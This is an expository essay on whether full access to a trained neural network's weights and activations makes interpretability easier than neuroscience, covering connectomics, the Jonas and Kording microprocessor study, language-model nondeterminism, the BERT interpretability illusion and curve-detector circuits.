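# Whether full observability makes interpretability easier than neuroscience

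## What full access provides and what neuroscientists have instead

Interpretability is the attempt to explain how a trained neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. A neural network is a large mathematical function built from many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. A training procedure adjusts the connections between the units until the network does its task well. Its developers therefore choose how it learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

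Neuroscientists have worked on a similar problem for far longer. A brain, too, is a web of connected units that nobody designed, and they want to know how its activity produces behaviour. The two fields now borrow freely from each other. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes the close study of networks as "a sort of connectomics in artificial systems". Connectomics is the mapping of which neurons connect to which, and the finished map is called a connectome.

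Full observability, or full access, means being able to read every connection strength in a network, compute every unit's activity on any input without measurement error, copy the whole network, and change any part of it. Anyone with a network's files has this access, but no neuroscientist has it for a mammalian brain. The slogan "neuroscience with superpowers" implies that full access makes interpretability easier than neuroscience. The fullest early case for that claim is *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay by Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Olah does not use the slogan, and he admits to knowing little neuroscience. He lists six advantages and urges his colleagues to exploit them ruthlessly, given how little of the human brain "countless brilliant neuroscientists" have come to understand after decades of work.

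### A network small enough to read

Most of the vocabulary fits into a network with two inputs, one hidden unit (a unit between input and output) and one output:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

y = v × h

The hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, a learned number that sets how strongly one part of the network affects another. It adds the results and a constant b, the bias, and replaces any negative total with zero. Suppose training produces w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1, b = −1 and v = 2, and each input is either 0 or 1. When both inputs are 1, h is 1 and the output is 2. Otherwise, h and the output are both 0.

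The value of h on a given input is the unit's activation. The unit responds to the property "both inputs are on". This property is a feature, which means something about the input that researchers take the network to represent. In large networks, a feature often corresponds to a combination of units rather than a single unit. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that someone proposes as the mechanism of one behaviour. In this example, the circuit is the entire network.

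Interpretability researchers often use two interventions. Ablation removes a part's contribution. For example, if we set h to 0, the output stays at 0 even when both inputs are on. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. If we save h = 1 from a run on (1, 1) and paste it into a run on (0, 1), the output becomes 2 instead of 0. A language model does this general kind of arithmetic with billions of weights.

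### Recording every unit

Olah's list begins with recording. A researcher can log how every unit in a network responds to millions of images, without laboratory work or noise. The units don't change, so the researcher can return to the same ones later to record anything the first pass missed. For the small network, the complete record has four lines, one for each pair of inputs.

Neuroscientists have no comparable access to any animal's brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field with the goal of a working computer model of a whole brain. It finds no organism in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. The closest attempts recorded about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. In mice, the most anyone had recorded was roughly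 one million neurons of the cortex, about 1% of the brain.

Even those figures overstate how much the recordings capture. The large recordings rely mostly on calcium imaging, in which neurons light up under a microscope as calcium enters them, typically with 1 to 30 samples a second. In many cell types, that is too slow to detect individual spikes, the electrical pulses with which neurons signal. Electrodes record spikes to the millisecond, but only from hundreds to a few thousand cells. Sessions last minutes to hours, and most of the animals have their heads clamped in place, though the microscope in *CortexCAM* (June 2026) can image cells across the cortex of freely moving mice. Most chemical signalling remains unmeasured, because sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of substances involved. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recording has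 grown about a hundredfold since 2008, but they still expect physical limits to prevent whole-brain recording in mammals for the foreseeable future.

### Wiring, with and without strengths

Maps of wiring have advanced faster, partly because the tissue is dead and can be imaged slowly. Technicians fix a brain, slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces the cells, and human proofreaders correct the result. The 2024 map of a female fruit fly's brain had 139,255 neurons and 50 million connections, according to Popular Science's *Scientists mapped every neuron of an adult animal's brain*. A map of the male fly's whole central nervous system, published in *Cell* in September 2026, covers over 166,000 neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date. Press accounts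 disagree about the number of connections. ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* gives about 125 million, while The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives more than 300 million.

The MICrONS project, a landmark in mouse neuroscience, measured activity and wiring in the same animal. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the project's April 2025 data release, reports that the team imaged around 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched natural and artificial stimuli, then reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses from the same tissue. The imaging took 14 separate scans, according to *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, so the team never recorded all 75,000 neurons at once. The reconstructed block is about a cubic millimetre,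 0.2% of the mouse brain's volume. A human brain has more than 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses, according to Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved*.

The table shows these counts alongside a trained network. The animal and human entries come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except the fly map's neuron count, which comes from ilSoftware.it.

| System | Largest simultaneous recording | Wiring map at the level of synapses |
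|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 50% of neurons | about ten complete maps |
| Larval zebrafish | about 80% of the brain | whole brain imaged, proofreading under way |
| Adult fruit fly | tens of thousands of neurons | complete, over 166,000 neurons |
| Mouse | about 1 million neurons, 1% of the brain | 1 mm³, about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses |
| Human | very small volumes, in clinical settings | 1 mm³, with 104 of some 16,000 neurons fully proofread |
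| Trained network | every unit | every connection and its exact weight |

The table's last cell lists Olah's second advantage. He points out that a connectome shows which neurons connect, but not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. Electron microscopy has improved since he wrote, but it still captures very little of the molecular detail that determines a synapse's strength.

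The small network shows that wiring alone doesn't determine what a network computes. Its wiring diagram has two lines into the hidden unit and one out. With the weights given above, the unit detects "both inputs on". If the bias changes from −1 to 0, it responds when either input is on. If w₂ also changes to −1, it responds only when the first input is on and the second is off. All three networks have the same connectome. Biologists have faced this problem longest with the worm. Hobbyists ran into it again within days of the male fly map's publication, when one of them connected a simulation of the fly's wiring to the video game *Doom*. The developers had to decide which cells would count as "move" and "shoot".

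Researchers who have a network's weights still have to work out how the network works. Olah's later note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, the machine instructions that remain when the programmer's readable source code is gone. The instructions contain everything the program does, but someone still has to reverse-engineer them.

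### Fewer units, better probes and a shared specimen

Olah's third advantage, weight-tying, comes from the design of certain networks rather than from researchers' access to them. Convolutional image-recognition networks apply the same small detector at every position in the picture, so thousands of units are copies with identical weights. Olah estimates that this often cuts the number of distinct units in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. He compares the roughly 150 million neurons of V1, the first visual area of the human cortex, with about 1,000 units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier that he and his colleagues studied closely. The comparison slightly favors the network, because it counts each set of copies once and every V1 cell separately, but a small team can still study 1,000 units one by one.

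His fourth advantage is a way to find out what a unit responds to without guessing in advance. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the input to raise one unit's activation. If a complete dog's head appears, the unit detects dogs' heads. If only an eye appears, it probably detects eyes, which happen to come with dogs. In the small network, if the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1 and start at (0.7, 0.6), the method raises both to 1, which shows that both matter. Olah cautions that the constraints researchers impose to keep the images legible also shape the result.

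Neuroscientists cannot run this procedure on a living neuron nearly as freely, so they run it on a stand-in. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) describes an artificial network trained on the responses of mouse visual neurons to natural videos. Researchers can test as many stimuli as they like on such a "digital twin". For *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), researchers checked a twin in three more mice by training one model on the animals' real responses to still images and another on the twin's predictions for the same images. The two models yielded closely similar optimised images, which is good evidence that the twin is a fair substitute for more recording. But agreement between two stand-ins does not settle a narrower worry that Olah had raised, that an optimised image may contain details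 that excite the stand-in but that the living neuron does not need.

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers can also edit the systems they study. Optogenetics lets neuroscientists make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then use light to switch them on or off. In *Three-dimensional multi-site random access photostimulation (3D-MAP)*, from 2022, experimenters simultaneously stimulated all the neurons they had identified in a volume of living brain and recorded the cells' calcium activity ten times a second. In a network, a researcher can set any unit to any value and can also alter a single weight, which is a much finer change than silencing a cell. Olah cites experiments that removed trees from generated pictures by ablating units, and one that blinded a game-playing agent to a particular enemy but left its other skills intact. In 2021, Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt a large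 part of a network by hand and inserted it back into the model.

The sixth advantage is social, because everyone who studies InceptionV1 studies the same network with exactly the same weights. Olah and his collaborators all know that unit 447 in layer 4c detects cars, and he once recognised by eye the units a distant colleague had used in a picture. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron usually loses access to it soon afterwards, and no one else's animal has that neuron. Flies are a partial exception. MRC LMB's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped* reports that wiring is consistent between animals, apart from about 0.5% of neurons with developmental defects. In mammalian cortex, individual neurons can't be matched between animals in this way.

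### Three meanings of "easier"

Zanichelli and colleagues define a brain emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics. Copying the file achieves this for an artificial network, so interpretability researchers start with what brain emulation researchers hope to achieve. But even a perfect copy doesn't by itself explain how the network works, so whether interpretability is easier than neuroscience depends on what "easier" means.

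"Easier" may mean that experiments take less work. Olah is right in this sense, and the table strongly supports him. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same point to recruit neuroscientists in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writing that data are much easier to collect on artificial networks than on biological ones.

Full access may bring correct explanations sooner, but it doesn't prevent wrong ones. Suppose a researcher tests the small network only on inputs where x₂ is 1. The hidden unit then tracks x₁ exactly, and ablating it abolishes the output, which seems to confirm that it is the "x₁ detector". That explanation is wrong, even though the recording is perfect and the intervention is clean. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, think this kind of error is common, and argue that better tools for observation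 have made the gap between seeing a feature and understanding the computation larger and subtler. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) similarly complains that a great many studies treat finding the parts that affect a behaviour as if it were explaining the mechanism. Because experiments on the network are quick, the researcher can discover the mistake in seconds, but only if someone thinks to set x₂ to 0.

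"Easier" may also mean that the whole system becomes understandable, but this claim has the least evidence. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more. When he wrote, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand. He would still "bet strongly" on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but such a scan could diagnose problems without explaining how the whole model works. In neuroscience's favor, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that biological limits on energy and firing make single neurons easier to interpret than they would otherwise be.

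### What would count as understanding

An explanation should predict the results of interventions nobody has tried. Lindsay (2023) describes the aim of connecting neural activity to function in similar terms, as explaining how a given change in a circuit produces a given change in behaviour. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to name the operation they think a part performs and to say beforehand where an effect should appear, which downstream quantities should change, and which should not. Someone who understands the small network can predict, before changing it, that raising the bias to 0 will make the output 2 when one input is active and 4 when both are.

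A stricter test is to replace the part with a hand-built one, as Cammarata and colleagues did. If the network behaves as before, the explanation was at least precise enough to implement. The result holds only for the inputs tried, though. For example, replacing the hidden unit with a rule that passes on the smaller of the two inputs leaves the outputs unchanged for every combination of zeros and ones. But when both inputs are 0.5, the original unit gives 0 and the replacement gives 0.5.

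That discrepancy is between algorithms in the sense used by the vision scientist David Marr, who argued in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system requires three levels of analysis. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level describes the procedure and the representations it works on, and the implementational level describes the physical system that carries out the procedure. For the small network, "Report whether both inputs are on" is a computational description. Adding the inputs and subtracting one is an algorithm for it, and taking the smaller input is another. Four stored numbers on a chip are an implementation.

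Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models and find that engineers know the hardware thoroughly and can write down the matrix multiplications that turn input text into output text. Engineers also chose the training objective, so they tend to assume they know what problem the model solves. But none of this reveals the procedure the model learned. A microprocessor's designers, by contrast, know all three levels, which made a microprocessor useful for testing the methods of neuroscience.

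## What neuroscience methods found in a fully recorded microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Computer System. They recorded all of the chip's activity, applied methods that neuroscience students learn, and compared the results with what engineers already know about the chip. Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that they wanted to escape a circular problem in which neuroscientists need data to tell whether their algorithms work, but need testable algorithms to tell whether the data are useful.

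The idea goes back to a humorous paper by Lazebnik (2002), *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, about research on programmed cell death, a field that was then producing about 10,000 papers a year and leaving reviewers as confused as authors. In Jonas and Kording's retelling, biologists obtain many identical radios, shoot them with metal particles, and try to match each damaged component to a fault in the sound. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined a neuropsychologist doing much the same with computers damaged by hammer blows. She learns that the video card is necessary for video, but not how the computer works. Both were thought experiments, but researchers could collect real data from the 6502.

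### The chip and its answer key

An earlier project, Visual6502, had mapped the chip. The team stripped several chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon in 72 tiles under light microscopes, and traced the wiring partly with software and partly by hand. The resulting map contains 3,510 transistors, which are electronic switches, and every connection between them. The photographs did not capture another 1,018 transistors, which hold wires at a default voltage. The team inferred them from the circuit's layout, so even this complete map depends a little on knowing how people design chips.

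A simulator built from the map gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording used three video games as "behaviours": *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They simulated ten seconds of each, enough for more than 250 video frames. The games ran without a player because the simulator was too slow and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware that connects a joystick.

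A good method should have recovered the account of a processor found in any computer architecture textbook. The chip reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. One instruction might make the arithmetic unit add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that hold one number each. The chip keeps the result or writes it to memory, then reads the next instruction. The parts also nest inside one another. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for eight-digit binary numbers, which is made of single-digit adders. Each of these is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

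### Wiring and lesions

Jonas and Kording first analyzed the chip's wiring. They had previously published a statistical method that sorts the cells in a connectome into types by their connections and the distances between them, and they applied it to the part of the chip that holds three of the registers. The method separated the transistors that store a value between clock ticks from those that mostly serve as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another group controlled how the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires.

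These groups correspond to real roles in the design, so this is one of the more successful analyses. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the "cell types" reflect each transistor's position in the circuit. The researchers could name the groups because they already knew the circuit. Someone who saw only the clusters would still have to work out that the chip stores numbers there, and why.

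Next they lesioned every transistor in turn. A lesion here means forcing the transistor permanently on, and a game counts as lost if the chip never draws its first frame. By their count, 1,565 lesions had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. (The four figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors are easy to misinterpret. If the chip can't start *Donkey Kong* without a certain transistor but starts the other two games normally, an experimenter following the usual logic of lesion studies would call it a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Jonas and Kording call that reading "grossly misleading". The same chip runs every game, and the games differ in the instructions it reads from outside, so no transistor specialises in *Donkey Kong*.

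A hypothetical fault in the adder shows how the mistake arises. The chip adds binary numbers column by column, carrying a 1 to the next column when needed, as people do on paper. Suppose a stuck transistor blocks the carry out of the fourth column, which is worth 16. Then 3 + 4 still gives 7, but 9 + 8 gives 1 instead of 17. A game that never needs this carry while starting up will boot normally. Another game may need it to calculate the memory address of its next instruction, so the chip reads from the wrong address and may never draw a frame. The same broken adder could therefore be labeled unnecessary, essential to every game, or specific to *Donkey Kong*, depending on which sums each game does while starting up, and testing a fourth game could change the label.

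A program that only added numbers would expose the fault much more clearly. Of the 256 possible pairings of the numbers' last four binary digits, 120 would give an answer exactly 16 too small and the rest would give the right answer, a pattern an engineer would recognise at once as a lost carry. Jonas and Kording write that they could have learned more from lesions if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step. They left custom code of that kind for future work and noted that biologists have no equivalent for a living organism. Researchers with full access to a trained network do have an equivalent, because they can choose every input, but they still have to guess which operation to isolate.

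### Patterns in the activity

The remaining analyses used recordings from the undamaged chip. A tuning curve plots how often a neuron fires against some property of a stimulus or action. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted every transistor's rate against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel in *Space Invaders*. A small number of transistors showed strong tuning. The paper displays five of them, and none is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuning comes from differences between stages of the game. If the screen is darker during a stage when the chip is doing some other task, every transistor used for that task will appear tuned to dark pixels.

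*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* next examined which of 64 transistors with roughly average spike rates switched together during the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Most pairs showed almost no correlation, as if each transistor acted independently. But a model that assumed independence predicted very poorly how often larger groups switched together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in neural recordings and often expect it to reveal something about how neurons interact. The chip's transistors produce remarkably similar statistics even though they interact in a very simple way.

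The researchers also pooled the transistor switching within small regions of the chip to imitate the local field potential, an electrical signal that sums the activity of many neighbouring neurons. The traces looked a lot like brain recordings. Slower rhythms carried more power than faster ones, roughly following a power law, which neuroscientists often take as a sign that a brain operates between order and disorder. Different regions also had their own rhythms. The chip's rhythms are by-products of repeated operations, and their particular frequencies and locations reveal little about which information goes where.

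Jonas and Kording also applied a version of Granger causality, a test of influence, to the same regional signals, using five regions whose functions they knew. The test compares a forecast of a signal *Y* based only on its own past with one that also uses the past of a second signal, *X*. If adding *X* improves the forecast, *X* "Granger-causes" *Y*. The test correctly indicated that the decoder influences the status bits, which record facts about recent results, and that the registers influence the accumulator, the register in which the chip does most of its arithmetic. In *Donkey Kong*, however, it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. The method recovered part of the design, but a user without the design could not have distinguished the correct links from the false one or known that a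 link was missing.

The last analysis took in all 3,510 transistors together. Put their activity in a table *X*, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for two smaller tables, *W* and *H*, with no negative entries, such that

X ≈ WH

Each row of *H* is a pattern over time, and the matching column of *W* shows how strongly each transistor takes part in it. Jonas and Kording used six such components, a number they picked by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared the components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component closely followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

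All three signals matter to the chip, but the clock paces every operation, so finding it in the activity doesn't help identify the operations. The labels also came from the list of 25 signals. A neuroscientist who extracts six components from a brain can compare them with stimuli and movements, but has no such list of the brain's internal signals.

### What the failure depends on

Jonas and Kording knew how the processor worked and judged how close each result came to that answer. They did not ask someone who had never seen the design to reconstruct it from the results. For Granger causality, their judgment was almost a score, since some links were right and others wrong. For most of the other methods it was an opinion, though a hard one to dispute, because no result came near the cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering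 a Neural Circuit* (2021) cites the study as a reason to define success formally. Its definition requires an account of a circuit to preserve how the circuit computes its function, as well as its inputs and outputs, through minimal interventions. This rules out swapping in a different system that behaves the same way.

The methods were also fairly basic. Jonas and Kording call them "classic" and describe their own use of them as naïve. They suggest that a method built to look for hierarchy, or one that compares several processors, might do better. In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), a question-and-answer session, Jonas said one response had been that the paper "has simply shown you are a bad experimentalist". Many other colleagues accepted the criticism of every method except their own. The complaint about experimental skill is partly fair, because each analysis stops after a single pass.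 A scientist who found a component that followed the read-write signal would next ask which transistors drive it. Jonas recommended quicker experiments, so that researchers could reject wrong hypotheses sooner.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, blame the failures of lesion studies on lesioning one part at a time. They evolved a tiny network that played *Space Invaders* modestly well, scoring 337 on average against 148 for random play. Removing one particular neuron hardly changed the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. Lesioning many different combinations of neurons and averaging each neuron's effect corrected this error, ranking the same neuron as the most important. On the 6502, though, just testing every pair of transistors would take more than six million lesions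 per game, and the labels would still depend on which games were tested. A ranking also does not show what a part does, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine their network's mechanism separately.

NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* proposes stimulation instead. An experimenter would vary the voltages on one transistor until its behaviour was clear, do the same with small groups to identify the logic gates, and then move up to adders and larger modules. Combined with the wiring map, this might eventually reveal the hierarchy that engineers draw. The plan is sensible for the chip, but it depends on knowing which transistors belong together. An experimenter who stimulated half of an adder and part of its neighbour would get confusing results. The article acknowledges that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether the brain has such a hierarchy.

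In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, published a month after the chip study, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues object to the study's use of the word "behaviour". They consider ten seconds of a game with no player only a fragment of activity. They also don't think a full recording of a person playing, analysed with better algorithms, would have been enough, because the analyst would still have no hypothesis for choosing among endless patterns. They would start as an engineer copying the machine might, by studying where objects appear on the screen, what earns points and how the game responds to the joystick. After that, they would ask how the chip meets those requirements.

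They propose this but do not report testing it. It would probably work better for the games than for the processor, because scoring rules and joystick responses are part of the game's program. The processor fetches and decodes instructions the same way for every game, and a different processor could run the same game. Still, Krakauer and colleagues are right that no one could have learned from the recordings which patterns to pursue, and Jonas agreed in *PLOS Science Wednesday* that neuroscientists too often neglect formal descriptions of what a behaviour computes.

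Jonas and Kording argue that most of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip is small and deterministic and has only one type of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neurons. Brains also reorganise after damage, which makes lesions harder to interpret, and Jonas knew of nothing comparable in the processor. But some differences make the brain easier to analyse. Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammalian brain has far more functional specialisation than the processor, so a brain lesion is more likely to hit something with a particular job. NeuWrite West adds that damage to neurons tends to change behaviour by degrees, while a damaged chip usually either runs or crashes, which gives an experimenter much less information. The methods' failure on the chip is therefore a good reason to doubt them on brains, but it can't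 establish that they fail there.

The best evidence about the role of data comes from people who had already worked out much of the chip. According to NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/Balazs' schematic and documents*, Balazs Beregnyei derived a circuit diagram of a 6502 from a photograph of its silicon and presented the work at a conference in 2011; he had no recordings of the chip's activity. NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/MOS 6502* records that the Visual6502 team published the chip's table of instructions and the timing of its data paths. These analysts were studying a documented type of machine, so they knew to search for registers and decoders. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), the neuroscience study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. Jonas and Kording similarly say of their own work that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained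 them.

Their result therefore supports a narrower claim than their statement that unlimited data are "in no way sufficient" for understanding a brain. Seven standard analyses of complete data from three games, run without a player, did not reveal the chip's organisation. People who knew what a processor contains did recover much of that organisation from a wiring map. It remains open whether an algorithm, or a person who had never seen a computer, could recover the same organisation by choosing better experiments. This matters for trained networks because nobody has a list of their parts, apart from the special cases that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes, in which researchers compile a known program into a network's weights.

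## Recording activity and reading the weights

Researchers who study a trained network can collect data as complete as Jonas and Kording's recordings of the microprocessor, and they rarely need to collect anything twice. Neuroscientists routinely repeat their measurements because a neuron responds differently to the same stimulus each time. The response depends partly on the animal's state and on random events inside cells, and the equipment adds errors.

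Suppose a neuron's response to a picture varies between presentations with a standard deviation of 5 spikes. The uncertainty in the average of *n* trials, known as the standard error, is

standard error = 5 / √n

If a neuron's spike count has a standard deviation of 5 spikes across trials, reducing the standard error of its average to 0.5 spikes takes 100 trials, and halving that error takes 400. Showing 1,000 pictures for two seconds each, 100 times per picture, takes almost 56 hours of recording. Repetition can also change the neuron. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* mentions synaptic fatigue, the weakening of a connection after heavy use, as a problem artificial networks don't have. A deterministic network, which always gives the same output for the same input, needs one run per picture.

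### Identical prompts, different answers

In practice, language models are not always deterministic. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. At a setting called temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and got 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

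The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication normally gets the same digits each time. But a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the usual software changes the order of addition with the size of the batch. The last digits of one user's calculation then depend on how busy the server is. Occasionally that changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from the new token.

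When the engineers used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. But in a speed test on a smaller model, their best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change a model's responses. So a researcher who records activations on one machine to explain an answer given by another may be studying a slightly different calculation. Unlike a neuroscientist, the researcher can remove this variation by keeping the hardware, software and batch the same.

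All this requires having the weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, and most outsiders can only send text and read the reply. They can't record an activation or control the batch, so they have less access to the model's inner workings than a neuroscientist with an electrode has to a brain. Only the company's staff and anyone they admit can fully observe those models. Other researchers use models with published weights, such as Qwen, or train small ones themselves, and then have to argue that their findings carry over to the closed models.

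### Which inputs to record

Even researchers who have a model's weights can't keep a record of every activation. Consider a language model with 32 layers that passes 4,096 numbers from each layer to the next for every token. At two bytes per number, the record takes 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token, or about 262 terabytes per billion tokens, not counting the values inside the layers. Researchers can avoid much of this storage by saving only the text and recomputing the activations when they need them. This takes more computing time, and neuroscientists can't recover unrecorded brain activity this way.

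The number of possible inputs is a more serious limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token prompts. A machine that ran a billion billion of them every second would need about 200 billion times the age of the universe to finish. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to run. Researchers can therefore record all of a network's activity on every input they test and still cover almost none of the inputs it could receive.

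*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how badly a sample of text can mislead. The researchers studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using the common method of finding the sentences that activate a unit most strongly and looking for what they share. They tested the same model on three collections of text and got a different pattern from each for unit 221 in the last layer. The top sentences from a set of questions on the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. In those from a set of novels, people took objects out of something, such as a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

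To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top activators or random picks. Both found a pattern in 80% of the groups that most activated a single unit, compared with 14% of the random groups. Each unit averaged 2.5 different patterns across four text collections. For combinations of units in random proportions, both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the groups. A list of similar sentences is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a specific job, since an arbitrary mixture of units produces one about as often.

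Bolukbasi and his colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. BERT represents each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where similar sentences lie close together and each text collection occupies its own region. The highest points in any direction within one collection are therefore often neighbours, and so resemble one another. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in Norway are cold and the ten northernmost towns in Australia are hot, so someone who studied only one country would draw the wrong conclusion about what "north" means.

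Some patterns appeared in more than one collection. In 23% to 30% of the unit-word pairs in each collection, the word became steadily more or less common as the unit's activation rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed such a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia question-answering text. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

Later researchers have tried to avoid the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies units that promote one particular next token and takes its examples from the Pile, a large mixture of text collections. It argues that both choices reduce the risk, but concedes that a unit might still reach its maximum activation in only one kind of text. The 2021 result is best read as a warning about short lists of top examples from a single source. A broader sample makes that mistake less likely, but researchers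 still have to choose which texts to include.

### What the worm's wiring left out

Reading the weights seems to avoid the need to sample inputs, because the weights are the same for every input. For the worm *C. elegans*, the nearest equivalent is the wiring map of its 302 neurons that White and colleagues published in 1986. Like other connectomes, it did not show whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, or how strong it was.

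Randi and colleagues (2023) measured some of what was missing in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and imaged calcium in many other neurons to see where the signal went. The results differed from predictions based on the anatomy. Experiments with mutant worms suggested that this was partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no wired connection to. Adding a sign and a strength to every wire on the map would therefore still leave out part of the signalling.

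A trained network has no such hidden routes. One unit affects another only through weights stored in the network's file, by arithmetic that engineers know exactly. Olah concludes that a patient researcher can "literally read algorithms directly off the weights". His best example is a group of units that detect curves.

### Reading a curve detector

The image classifier InceptionV1 contains ten units in a middle layer that respond to curved edges at different orientations. To learn how the network builds them, researchers first worked out what the units in the previous layer respond to. They then plotted the weights from each earlier unit to a curve detector. In a convolutional network, these weights form a small grid, with one weight for each position where the earlier unit's feature might appear, so the plot is a small picture. Weights from units that detect lines and simpler curves are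 positive where those shapes follow the path of the larger curve, and negative where their orientation conflicts with it.

A simplified detector for an arch shows how this works. From left to right, an arch rises, levels off and then falls. The detector has a weight of +1 for a rising line on the left, a flat line at the top and a falling line on the right. It has a weight of −1 for a line of any other orientation in those places, and a bias of −2. An arch scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the unit responds. A straight horizontal line matches only at the top and scores 1 − 1 − 1 − 2 = −3, so the unit outputs 0. Someone who sees these weights can predict both results without showing the network a picture. Rotating the whole arrangement gives a detector for a curve at another angle.

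The prediction depends on knowing that the earlier units detect rising, flat and falling lines. If one of those labels is wrong, the interpretation of the curve detector is wrong too, even though every weight is known exactly. The labels come from examining the units' activity on a sample of inputs, so this way of reading weights relies on that sample too.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account by building the circuit themselves. They wrote a short program that set the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, following the algorithm they had inferred instead of copying the trained weights. They then showed artificial curves of many sizes and orientations to both versions, and the hand-made detectors responded approximately as the originals did. This is strong evidence for the main idea, but they may have missed some details because the match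 was only approximate, and artificial curves are simpler than photographs.

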